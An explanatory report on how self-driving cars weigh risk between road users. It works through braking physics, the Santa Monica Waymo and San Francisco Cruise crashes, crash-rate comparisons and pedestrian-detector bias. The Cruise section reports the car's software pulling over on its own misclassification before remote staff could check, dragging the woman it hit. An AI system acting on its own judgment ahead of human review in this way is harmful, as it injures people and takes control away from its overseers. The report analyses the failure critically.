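The best reason to keep the term is that a car's estimates of probability may be badly wrong, so it makes sense to avoid the worst outcomes even if they seem very unlikely. But a company can get much of this protection by limiting the car's speed near people, which reduces the harm of a collision whatever its probability.

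Geisslinger and colleagues include a responsibility term partly because it seems fair and partly to discourage people from deliberately stepping in front of self-driving cars. Like pedestrians' uncertainty about what human drivers will do, this deterrent works only if the car might hurt someone. Some of the people most likely to step out without looking are also the least able to respond to the deterrent.

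The child who steps out from behind the parked van has probably left the area that a pedestrian can legally reach, so the planner assigns the child some responsibility, say a share of 0.5. Suppose that braking in the lane leaves the child with a risk of 0.30 and the passenger with none, while braking and scraping along the van leaves the child with 0.10 and the passenger with 0.15. Scraping the van has the lower combined risk, 0.25 against 0.30. But the discount for responsibility halves the weight of the child's risk, so scraping the van scores 0.20 and staying in the lane scores 0.15. The car therefore stays in its lane and is more likely to hurt the child.

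An obvious correction is to exempt children, but German rule 9 bans distinctions based on age, and current systems cannot reliably detect it.

Adults can have good excuses too. Geisslinger and colleagues admit that their planner cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger. A company could avoid both problems by never discounting the risk to anyone not enclosed in a vehicle. It could still keep the small share of responsibility that drivers bear for bringing a heavy vehicle onto the road.

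### Who should set the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues left the weights and the maximum acceptable risk open. They wrote that these values should come from a social consensus among all road users, but also that countries or even individuals might want different ones, and that it is important to let users choose. These aims conflict because, as with the ethical knob, a passenger's choice would also apply to a cyclist who had not consented to it.

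In the thesis, Geisslinger tried to find the weights with an online survey. Each of the nine questions offered two options and showed the probability and severity of harm to two people. The questions did not mention cars. Participants did not know which of the two people they might be, which follows Rawls's idea that people choose fairer rules if they do not know their own position. Geisslinger then calculated which combination of weights best matched each participant's answers.

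The average weights of the 247 participants were 53.5% for total risk, 34.7% for the worst-off and 11.7% for equality. For 80.6% of participants, some combination of the three principles fitted all nine of their answers, whereas about 7% would be expected if people answered at random. This is fairly good evidence that many people think about risk in roughly these terms.

The survey is poor evidence for any particular set of weights. Most participants were men in their twenties, and most were German. Their answers also differed widely, especially on how much weight to give the worst-off, for which the average was 34.7%. Geisslinger acknowledges that an average of such different views is a compromise and not a consensus.

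The survey also left out some of the most important choices. It had no questions about how much risk is acceptable in exchange for a shorter journey, although this trade-off determined whether the car would pass the cyclist or wait. Geisslinger set the weight on speed, and the overall weight on risk, by experiment. The survey had no questions about responsibility either, which would have needed many more questions.

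Democratic institutions already set speed limits, and Geisslinger and colleagues point out that a speed limit implicitly determines how much danger a society accepts in return for mobility. A regulator could similarly set a maximum acceptable risk for self-driving cars after public consultation, and require companies to publish how much risk their cars are programmed to take to save a minute. It could also forbid planning software from giving a passenger's risk more weight than a pedestrian's.

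A simpler cost function would leave fewer weights to argue about. In Geisslinger's simulations, the planner that counted only total risk did slightly less harm overall than the one that combined three principles, and only slightly more harm to pedestrians and cyclists (1.58 compared with 1.50). But a planner that counts only total risk might put one person in great danger to make several others a little safer. A maximum acceptable risk for each person limits that danger directly, with one number that the public can understand and a regulator can check.

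Geisslinger tested the threshold with the combined planner and the standard one, but not with total risk alone, so a company would have to test this version itself. Unless the tests show a serious problem, this version is a better starting point than a formula with three ethical weights that nobody has the authority to choose.

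## Acting in the seconds before and after a collision

Planners that divide risk between road users compare trajectories over about two seconds. If a child steps out 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 40 km/h, the car will reach the child in 1.1 seconds unless it brakes or steers away. How much either can achieve in that time depends mainly on the car's speed.

### Stopping within 12 metres

A car covers some distance before its brakes act and more while it slows down:

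*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*b*

Here *d* is the stopping distance, *v* is the car's speed, *t* is its reaction time and *b* is how hard it brakes. Suppose the car reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s², which is close to the limit for good tyres on a dry road. From 40 km/h (11.1 m/s), it travels 3.3 metres before braking and 7.7 metres while braking. It stops after 11 metres, one metre short of the child.

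From 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the car travels 4.2 metres before it brakes. It then needs 12.1 metres to stop but has only 7.8, so it hits the child at √(13.9² − 2 × 8 × 7.8), or about 8.2 m/s (30 km/h). If it had approached 10 km/h slower, it would have narrowly missed the child.

A human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react does much worse. At 30 km/h, the driver's car covers 12.5 metres before the brakes act, so it hits the child without slowing at all. The percentages in this table are the approximate risk of death for an adult hit at that speed:

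| Approach speed | Self-driving car, reacting in 0.3 s | Human driver, reacting in 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | Stops after 4 m | Stops after 10 m |
| 30 km/h | Stops after 7 m | Hits at 30 km/h (1%) |
| 40 km/h | Stops after 11 m | Hits at 40 km/h (3%) |
| 50 km/h | Hits at 30 km/h (1%) | Hits at 50 km/h (10%) |
| 60 km/h | Hits at 46 km/h (6%) | Hits at 60 km/h (27%) |

The risks come from a curve in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024), fitted to 202 recent American crashes. Serious injuries are much more common than deaths. On this curve, an adult's risk of serious or fatal injury is about 16% at 30 km/h and rises to slightly under 50% just below 49 km/h.

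Other data give different risks at the same speed. *The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality* (2019) pooled 20 studies and estimated a 5% risk of death at 30 km/h and a 50% risk at 59 km/h, but found signs of publication bias. The sources agree more closely on how steeply the risk rises with speed. *Understanding the Role of Covariates in Numerical Reconstructions of Real-World Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Collisions* (2025) cites records of 2,127 collisions in which the risk of death at 50 km/h was more than twice that at 40 km/h and more than five times that at 30 km/h.

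The percentages in the table don't strictly apply to the child. Monfort and Mueller left out everyone under 16 because a vehicle's height affects a short person differently. The front edge of the bonnet on the median pickup in their sample was 109 centimetres above the ground, around shoulder height for many nine-year-olds. Between 24 km/h and 56 km/h, an adult's risk of serious injury rose from 11% to 91% with that pickup and from 9% to 52% with the median car. IIHS, the American insurers' research institute that ran the study, concludes in *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024) that even a limit of 25 mph (40 km/h) may be too high where many people walk.

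Suppose the passenger has said "hurry", so the car drives at 50 km/h instead of 40. This saves 5.4 seconds on a street 300 metres long. It also means the car hits the child at 30 km/h, and the planner's later decisions are unlikely to make up for that.

### What the car knows in that second

The perception software may change its label for a half-hidden child several times before the child is fully visible. The car gets closer to the child while it waits for a confident label. At 40 km/h, it stops in time if it reacts in 0.3 seconds, but hits the child at about 6 km/h if it takes 0.4 seconds. At 50 km/h, the extra 0.1 seconds raises the impact speed from 30 to 34 km/h.

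The car can avoid this delay by braking for anything solid in its path, regardless of how it classifies the object. This causes more false alarms, such as an emergency stop for a large plastic bag.

Tyre grip is another limit. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 5 m/s², it hits the child at 22 km/h if it approaches at 40 km/h. To stop in time, it would have to approach at 34 km/h or less. The planner therefore needs an estimate of the grip before the emergency, because the grip is only certain once the car brakes.

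Steering reduces the grip available for braking. The two accelerations combine like the shorter sides of a right-angled triangle whose longest side is the total available, so a car with 8 m/s² available that uses 5 m/s² for steering has about 6.2 m/s² left for braking.

Full braking can also cause a rear-end collision. If a human driver is following 10 metres behind at 40 km/h and takes 1.5 seconds to react, that driver will hit the stopped self-driving car at about 37 km/h. The impact could injure people in both cars and push the front car over the last metre towards the child. But braking at 5 m/s² to protect the driver behind would mean hitting the child at 22 km/h, as on the wet road. The people in the cars have seat belts and bodywork to protect them, so the self-driving car should still brake fully. If its planner detects a tailgater early, the car can slow down gradually before it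 reaches the van, which protects both the child and the driver behind.

The car needs more information to swerve than to brake. It has to determine whether the next lane is empty, whether anything is approaching fast from behind in that lane, and which way the child will move. A child running out from behind the van can cover about three metres in a second, in the direction the car would swerve, and the parked van blocks the space behind the child.

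### Braking in the lane or steering round

Braking distance rises with the square of speed, while the distance needed to swerve rises only in proportion to it. Moving 2 metres sideways at 8 m/s² takes 0.7 seconds at any speed. Leaving out the reaction time, the two manoeuvres compare like this:

| Speed | Distance to brake to a stop | Distance to move 2 m sideways |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4 m | 6 m |
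| 40 km/h | 8 m | 8 m |
| 50 km/h | 12 m | 10 m |
| 100 km/h | 48 m | 20 m |

Real swerves take longer because the steering force has to build up and the car then has to straighten, so braking is still the better choice at speeds somewhat above 40 km/h. On a fast road, however, a car may be able to steer round an obstacle when it cannot stop in time. The advice to brake in practically every case therefore suits city streets better than motorways.

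At 50 km/h, neither braking nor swerving alone would avoid the child 12 metres ahead. The swerve would take 14 metres, including the distance travelled before the car reacts. The car could do both, but if it uses 5 m/s² for steering and 6.2 m/s² for braking, it moves at most 1.1 metres sideways before reaching the child. That might be enough if the child is at the edge of its path. If not, the car hits the child at 35 km/h, compared with 30 km/h under full braking alone.

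At those impact speeds, an adult's risk of serious injury is about 23% and 16%. The combined manoeuvre lowers the risk to the person ahead only if the car misses them more than about 30% of the time. If it misses them half the time, their risk falls from 16% to about 12%, but the car also enters the oncoming lane and puts somebody else in danger. Approaching at 40 km/h would have cut the risk to zero without endangering anyone else.

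A swerve that fails to avoid a pedestrian can also change the pedestrian's injury. The 2025 review of collision reconstructions reports simulations in which steering and evasive manoeuvres produced more sideways force on the pedestrian's head, which may make the injury more severe. A planner that estimates harm from impact speed alone would not account for this.

The public seems to favour braking in the lane for other reasons. Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve?* describes two experiments by the psychologist Björn Meder and colleagues, published in *Risk Analysis*. In the first, 872 people read about a self-driving car with a pedestrian suddenly in its path. The car could brake in its lane, with a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of hitting the pedestrian, or swerve right and brake, which might hit a bystander on the pavement. Some participants were told that the chance of hitting the bystander was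 50%, and others that the car could not estimate it.

More than 85% of participants preferred the car to stay in its lane when they knew the risk to the bystander, and about 70% did when they did not know it. Participants still considered staying more acceptable than swerving when the pedestrian and the bystander were equally likely to be hit. Nobody chose to swerve when the risk was 20% for the pedestrian and 50% for the bystander.

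In the second experiment, 766 people judged the car after learning what had happened. If the car had stayed in its lane, a collision made no difference to their view of what it should have done. If it had swerved, about 40% preferred swerving when nobody was hit, but fewer than 20% did when somebody was.

People will forgive an unlucky stop more readily than an unlucky swerve, so a company could decide that its cars should never swerve. That might reduce the blame it receives, but not necessarily the number of people hurt. The experiments also placed a bystander where the car would swerve. They did not test reactions to steering into an empty lane, which many of the same people might have welcomed, or to driving more slowly in the first place.

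The better argument for braking by default is that it works even when the car has poor information. Full braking reduces harm even if the software has mistaken a child for a bin, and other drivers expect a car to brake. A swerve based on a wrong estimate can injure someone who would otherwise have been safe.

The car can also steer within its lane while it brakes, using any free space, provided that this reduces braking only slightly. It should leave the lane only if it has been tracking the adjacent space since before the emergency, has found that space empty, and can be expected to clear the person with room to spare. A computer has an advantage over a human driver because it can keep an escape route up to date throughout the drive. If the car has no escape route, it should brake in a straight line.

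Recent models of human driving also include the choice of manoeuvre. In June 2026, Waymo introduced ReD, a simulated careful driver developed with TU Delft in the Netherlands (Waymo, 2026). ReD can brake, swerve or do both, and can slow down before any conflict arises. Waymo's earlier model, NIEON, deals mainly with when an attentive driver would react. In January 2026, Waymo used NIEON to defend its car's behaviour in a collision very like the one beside the parked van.

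### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The fullest public account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents.

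The car was empty, having just dropped off a passenger outside the school and turned left at a stop sign. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went round its front and ran across the road. A large Chevrolet Suburban had hidden her until then. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) in a 25 mph zone. It braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

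Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo says the difference demonstrates its "material safety benefit".

If the figures are right, the car's lower impact speed reduced the risk of serious injury. For an adult, Monfort and Mueller's curve puts that risk at about 9% at 14 mph and 3% at 6 mph. Waymo also set a demanding standard by comparing the car with a human who reacts quickly. If both drivers brake at 8 m/s², a human who hits her at 14 mph started braking only about a quarter of a second after the car. Someone who took 1.5 seconds to react would have hit her at the full 17 mph.

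But the comparison starts with both drivers at 17 mph. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman objects that a careful and competent driver would already have slowed down for the school run, and that Waymo's model leaves out whether the car should have done so. A child appearing between stopped vehicles outside a school at drop-off time is an ordinary event. Koopman also told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that older drivers have much better safety records than young drivers despite slower reflexes, and that a careful driver might have taken another route.

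By Waymo's own figures, a slightly lower speed could have prevented the collision. Braking equally hard over the same distance takes the same amount off the square of a car's speed, whatever speed it starts from. The Waymo slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph or less, which took off at least 17² − 6², or 253. Stopping from 15 mph requires taking off only 15², or 225, so at that speed the car would have stopped before reaching the girl. The modelled human driver, also approaching at 15 mph, would still have hit her at roughly 10 mph. This assumes that she came into view at the same distance and that the car braked just as hard, but it does not depend on the exact reaction time.

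The 15 mph figure is also the speed limit in the school zone that the car had left about 40 feet (12 metres) before the point of impact. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably speeding inside the zone. The NTSB has not said so. The inference is weak because the car had just turned at a stop sign, and a gentle acceleration of about 1 m/s² would have taken it from 15 to 17 mph between leaving the zone and beginning to react.

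If the car obeyed both limits, the problem is harder to fix, because it lies in treating the end of the zone as the end of the danger, although children were getting out of cars on both sides of the sign.

Koopman goes too far in writing that Waymo came "so very close to a fatal crash". On the American curve, an adult hit at 17 mph by a car that never braked would have a less than 1% risk of dying, though the risk for a nine-year-old hit by an SUV could be higher. The argument about caution does not depend on the crash having been nearly fatal.

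Steering would probably not have helped the girl. She came from the car's left and had almost crossed in front of it when it hit her near its right headlight. Swerving right would have turned the car in the direction she was moving, and swerving left would have taken it towards the queue.

NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, opened its own investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), five days after the collision. The agency is investigating whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" given the time, the place and the children present, and plans to examine how Waymo's cars are meant to behave in and near school zones. It describes the vehicle that hid the girl as double-parked, while the NTSB, working from video, describes a queue at a stop sign. The difference affects how unusual the street looked, but either situation should have prompted extra care.

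The NTSB's report of 3 March gives no probable cause. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, which would show what the girl was doing before she emerged. ReD could also help answer Koopman, since it can represent a driver who slows down in advance, but Waymo's announcement of ReD does not mention Santa Monica. The company could publish the speed at which a driver modelled by ReD would have passed that queue.

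### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

The Waymo in Santa Monica behaved better after the impact than the car in the worst American robotaxi crash of 2023. It stopped almost immediately and stayed where it was. A remote assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from reports that Cruise had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent. The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, the woman began to cross the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal.

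| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7.9 before | She steps into the crossing. The Cruise car, at 5.5 mph, keeps accelerating because it predicts that she will be out of its way |
| 4.7 before | She stops in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic |
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph, in view of the Cruise car's camera. The Cruise car continues at 17.6 mph |
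| 2.0 before | The Cruise car stops tracking her reliably |
| 0.78 before | The impact with the Nissan has thrown her into the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
| 0.25 before | The Cruise car sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 after | It stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 after | It begins to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph |
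| 8.8 after | It stops for good |

The driver of the Nissan, who fled, caused the first collision, but the Cruise car missed several chances to avoid the second. Its software predicted crossing paths for the woman and the Nissan but did not account for a possible collision between them. Exponent found that the car would have avoided her completely if it had begun braking as soon as she entered its lane. It had lost track of her by then, and it eventually braked because it detected an unidentified object in its path.

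The car's speed also mattered. It accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 mph in 2.6 seconds while the woman was walking across its lane, although California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crossing to slow down. At 12 mph, the car would have travelled 4.2 of the 6.6 metres during a 0.78-second delay, and could have stopped within the remaining 2.4 metres by braking at 8 m/s².

### How a safe rule did harm

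Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over to a safe stop after some kinds of collision, which kept them out of the way of traffic and ambulances. The company had already faced harsh criticism for stranded cars that blocked San Francisco's streets, and Koopman suspects that this criticism influenced the design.

The rule depended on knowing what the car had hit. Just before the impact, the car's own bodywork had largely blocked the lidar's view of the woman, and the collision detection system misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over is reasonable after many sideswipes. The car began to pull over a twentieth of a second after stopping, before remote staff could see what had happened. They connected within five seconds, but the car was already dragging her.

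Evidence of the mistake was available throughout. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs, and one front wheel spun because her body was holding the car back. The software treated the spinning wheel as a fault in the car's motion and slowed the car to a stop. Otherwise, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

A rule that cars should pull over immediately after a collision can be right nearly every time and still do more harm than good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet has 1,000 collisions, that one of them leaves a person trapped under the car, and that waiting in the lane for a minute carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of another crash with a serious injury. If every car waits, the expected number of extra serious injuries is 0.1. If every car pulls over at once, it is about 1, because of the trapped person, even though pulling over was the better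 choice in the other 999 collisions.

Waiting only after collisions with people would reduce the figure to 0.002, but only if the software could identify every such collision, which the Cruise car could not do. A car therefore has to treat doubt as a reason to stay still. If it tracked a pedestrian nearby in the last few seconds, hit something it could not identify, or has a wheel that spins for no clear reason, it should assume that somebody may be underneath.

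Koopman recommends that no vehicle move after a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who might be under the vehicle. In practice, the car should hold its brakes and connect to remote staff, who should call the emergency services at once. They should let the car move only after they have checked the whole area around and beneath it. If the cameras cannot show that area, someone at the scene has to look. The time limits that let a stuck car creep out of a lane on its own should not apply after an impact that might have involved a person.

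Remote staff can also make mistakes. Those handling the Cruise car saw the woman on its bonnet, but Cruise's response team still recorded a "minor collision" after hearing from them. A bystander called an ambulance, and there is no sign that either group did. Staff need a fixed procedure for possible injuries so that nobody has to judge how serious an injury is from delayed video.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. It told NHTSA that the cars might try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary" after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground. That description closely matches the crash, but the wider fault was that the software let the car move based on its initial identification of what it had hit.

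### What Cruise told regulators

By the time Cruise's staff met regulators on the morning after the crash, more than 100 people at the company knew that the car had dragged the woman. What they disclosed varied with the audience:

- **City officials** saw the full video and discussed the dragging with Cruise.
- **California's DMV** said that Cruise did not disclose the dragging, and that it learned of it later from another agency. Cruise blamed internet problems for interrupting the video.
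- **NHTSA** heard a summary that left the dragging out, and technical trouble stopped that part of the video from playing. Cruise sent a copy of the full video the same day, but its written report omitted the dragging, as did another report ten days after the crash.
- **Journalists** saw a video that ended at the moment of impact.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise said this was partly because of what it had failed to disclose. Its chief executive resigned, and the company cut about a quarter of its workforce.

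Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. But the firm criticized staff for never describing the dragging aloud when the video failed, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. In the later criminal case, however, Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The company agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors can revive the case if it breaks the terms of the deal.

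The omission also put people at risk, because Cruise kept other cars with the same rule about pulling over on the road while regulators did not know what the rule had caused. After a serious collision, a company should send regulators the full recording with a written description that starts with the worst thing its car did. It should also keep similar vehicles off the road until it knows whether they would do the same.

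### Whether the car chooses whom to hit

Some people in the industry say that questions about which victim a self-driving car would choose are based on a myth. Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* ("Self-driving cars will never choose who lives and who dies") reports this view from David Twohig, who has worked for Waymo. He argues that such a car should, in theory, never get into a situation where it cannot prevent an accident.

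The Santa Monica and San Francisco collisions are counterexamples to the theory, since both cars reached a point where they could no longer avoid hitting someone. A car could come close to Twohig's ideal only by always driving slowly enough to stop for anyone who might step out. With the reaction time and brakes assumed here, a car passing a row of parked vans could go no faster than about 25 km/h if it had to stop for a child stepping out 5 metres ahead. Companies do not promise to drive that cautiously everywhere.

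A narrower version of the claim is better supported. Neither car compared two possible victims, and no evidence suggests that either had a rule for doing so. Both collisions depended on ordinary matters such as speed, prediction and tracking, which supports the philosophers who think dilemma cases get too much attention.

Even so, a car can affect who gets hurt without comparing the people involved. The Cruise car commanded both steering and braking, and a rule about when to steer shifts risk between the person ahead and the people alongside. Letting the instruction "hurry" make the car drive past the van faster puts the passenger's time ahead of the child's safety.

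## Testing whether the decisions are good enough for everyone

A company can choose sensible values and fair weights and still build a car that drives badly, so someone has to judge the finished car. Testers can put it through simulated scenarios, compare its driving with a model of an attentive human driver, or count its crashes on public roads.

### Three kinds of evidence

Simulation lets testers repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times without hurting anyone. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. Autoware had 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also exposed unsafe situations that nobody had known about.

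A simulation can still leave out situations its makers didn't think of, and the other drivers in it may behave unrealistically. Most driving scenarios don't include a passenger, so a company needs separate tests of how the car responds to instructions.

Testers can compare the car with a model of an attentive driver in a single event, before a fleet has driven far. Waymo's model is called NIEON, short for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". The model starts only when the conflict does, so it cannot show whether the car approached too fast in cases such as the Santa Monica collision.

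Crash rates show what happens on real streets, but only after the cars have put people at risk. They also leave out near misses and delayed ambulances. They usually combine many versions of the software, so a company that relied on crash rates alone could not tell whether last week's update had made its cars worse.

### Waymo's crash record

The latest peer-reviewed comparison covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, divided crashes into eleven types and compared Waymo's rate for each with that of human drivers. Waymo had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

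Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, driven up to the end of June 2026. The second and third columns give numbers of crashes:

| Crashes that injured someone | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involving a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Involving a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% |
| Between vehicles at a junction | 15 | 404 | 96% |
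| One vehicle running into the back of another | 88 | 169 | 48% |

The human figures come from police records and mileage estimates for ordinary passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo weights them towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes. It also raises the human injury figures to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police.

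Most of Waymo's reduction in injury crashes remains without that correction. With it, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with Waymo's 0.67, a reduction of 82%. Multiplying the human figure by 0.68 removes the correction and leaves about 2.56, which lowers the reduction to 74%.

The American insurers' institute, IIHS, did its own analysis. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one. For Waymo's driverless cars, the answer was yes or maybe for 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human rate of 4.06.

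The study is much less informative about pedestrians and cyclists because it includes only one Waymo crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. Waymo's crash rate with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.38 to 3.69, so the data are consistent with a rate much lower or much higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's later figures are far more precise, but they depend more on the company's choice of benchmark.

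Both sets of data help answer Koopman's worry about a robotaxi that brakes unpredictably and keeps getting hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into the back of cars driven by humans. The interval around that estimate just includes no difference, but there is no sign of an increase.

### How fair the comparison is

The choice of benchmark makes the most difference in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS put it at 1.27. Waymo's benchmark reflects the busy streets where its cars work and includes the correction for unreported crashes. The IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area and has no correction. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 90% below the first benchmark but only 47% below the second.

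The 47% figure understates Waymo's advantage, because Waymo's 0.67 includes minor injuries that nobody would have reported to the police. When Teoh and colleagues applied their own standard to both sides, Waymo's rate of injury crashes in San Francisco was about 76% lower. Waymo therefore has an advantage under both methods, but the size of that advantage in any one city is uncertain.

Empty cars also lower the injury rate for driverless crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless crashes happened with nobody inside the vehicle. Of 167 comparable driverless crashes, 28% injured someone, compared with 66% of crashes involving human drivers. The rate was 44% for driverless cars with people in them, so the empty vehicles accounted for about 42% of the gap in injury rates.

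Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are also down 82%. This is a good answer to the claim that empty cars explain most of the benefit. Empty cars also make crashes less harmful because nobody inside can be hurt, although this benefit shrinks if empty taxis add to the traffic.

The companies write the crash reports themselves. Jang used a language model to read them and compared its answers with the separately recorded points of contact. Those records showed that the self-driving car had struck the other party in 26 crashes, but the model's answers matched in only seven of them. Researchers should therefore use the recorded contact points, not the companies' written accounts, to decide which vehicle hit which.

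Some objections concern where the cars drive. Analysts complain that Waymo uses only roads it has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Almost half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. None of Waymo's main cities gets much snow. The results support Waymo's cars within their operating limits, and no other company publishes enough mileage data for a similar calculation.

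The most basic objection is that the average human driver sets a low standard. Streetsblog USA (2026) describes the bar as "way too low" in the web address of an article. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It can at least compare its cars with newer vehicles, which tend to have better safety equipment. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re studied insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that injury claims were 90% lower for Waymo's cars than for recent human-driven models.

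### Why deaths take so long to count

Fatal crashes are rare even among human drivers. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, vehicles with human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or one for every 45 million miles. If a fleet is exactly as dangerous as human drivers, its probability of driving *m* million miles without a fatal crash is:

*P* = e^(−*m*/45)

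Waymo's cars had no fatal crash in the 50 million miles the study covers, but the probability *P* that a fleet no safer than human drivers would do the same is about 0.33. To bring *P* down to 5%, a fleet needs about 136 million miles without a fatal crash. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) notes that the accident-free driving needed for such proofs is commonly called unaffordable. Companies usually start with a few vehicles and add more if nothing alarming happens.

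Waymo has now driven 271.3 million miles. Human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over that distance, and news reports describe at least two involving Waymo. The first was in San Francisco in January 2025, and NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. The second was in Tempe that September. According to Boing Boing (2025), a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and another vehicle then hit him.

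If there were no others, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a 6% chance of two or fewer, so the result just misses the usual 5% threshold.

Extending the estimate to early December 2026 makes the result slightly stronger. At Waymo's earlier pace of 4 million miles a week, the total would be about 360 million miles, in which human drivers would have had eight fatal crashes. A third fatal crash involving Waymo happened in Dallas in August, when another vehicle hit a man and pushed him into a Waymo coming the other way (*FOX 4's Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*). At the human rate, the probability of three or fewer fatal crashes is about 4%, but a fourth that the news missed would raise it to 10%.

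These calculations include every fatal crash regardless of blame, because the human figures do too. They use a benchmark for all urban roads in the study, not one matched to Waymo's current streets. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to test deaths separately. Its best substitute is crashes that cause serious injury or death. Waymo had about three of these, where human drivers would have had 58.

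A smaller advantage would take far longer to prove. A company would need to drive roughly 6.5 billion miles to have a good chance of showing that its fleet has 20% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. At 4 million miles a week, that would take about 31 years. A new company whose cars are only slightly safer than human drivers will therefore have to rely on injury data, simulations and test tracks for a long time.

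### Whether the car sees everyone equally well

An average can hide a group that gains much less than others. Researchers have mostly looked for such gaps in pedestrian detectors, the networks that find people in camera images.

Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, first released in 2023. They labelled the people in the images by apparent age, gender and skin tone, then counted whom each detector missed. The proportion of children missed was 20.14% higher than that of adults. Detection also differed significantly between men and women at night.

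The evidence on skin tone is less consistent. The first version of the study reported a gap of 7.52% between people with light and dark skin, which grew in poor light, but the final version emphasizes age. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) also found that standard detectors were less precise for people with darker skin. These results are less certain than those for age because skin tone is hard to label in a street image, where a person may be 30 pixels tall and wearing a coat.

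The finding about children has more support. Brandao (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, tested 24 leading methods of that time and found that all of them missed children more often than adults. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) extends the subject to body position and partly hidden people, like the child stepping out from behind the van.

Researchers have studied wheelchair users much less. Jutta Treviranus, a specialist in inclusive design in Toronto, has described showing early driving models a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The models would have driven on and hit her. After training on more images of wheelchairs, they produced the same decision with greater confidence, because most wheelchair users in the images moved forwards. This is one person's account of old models, but it shows why adding more examples of typical movement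 may not help someone who moves unusually.

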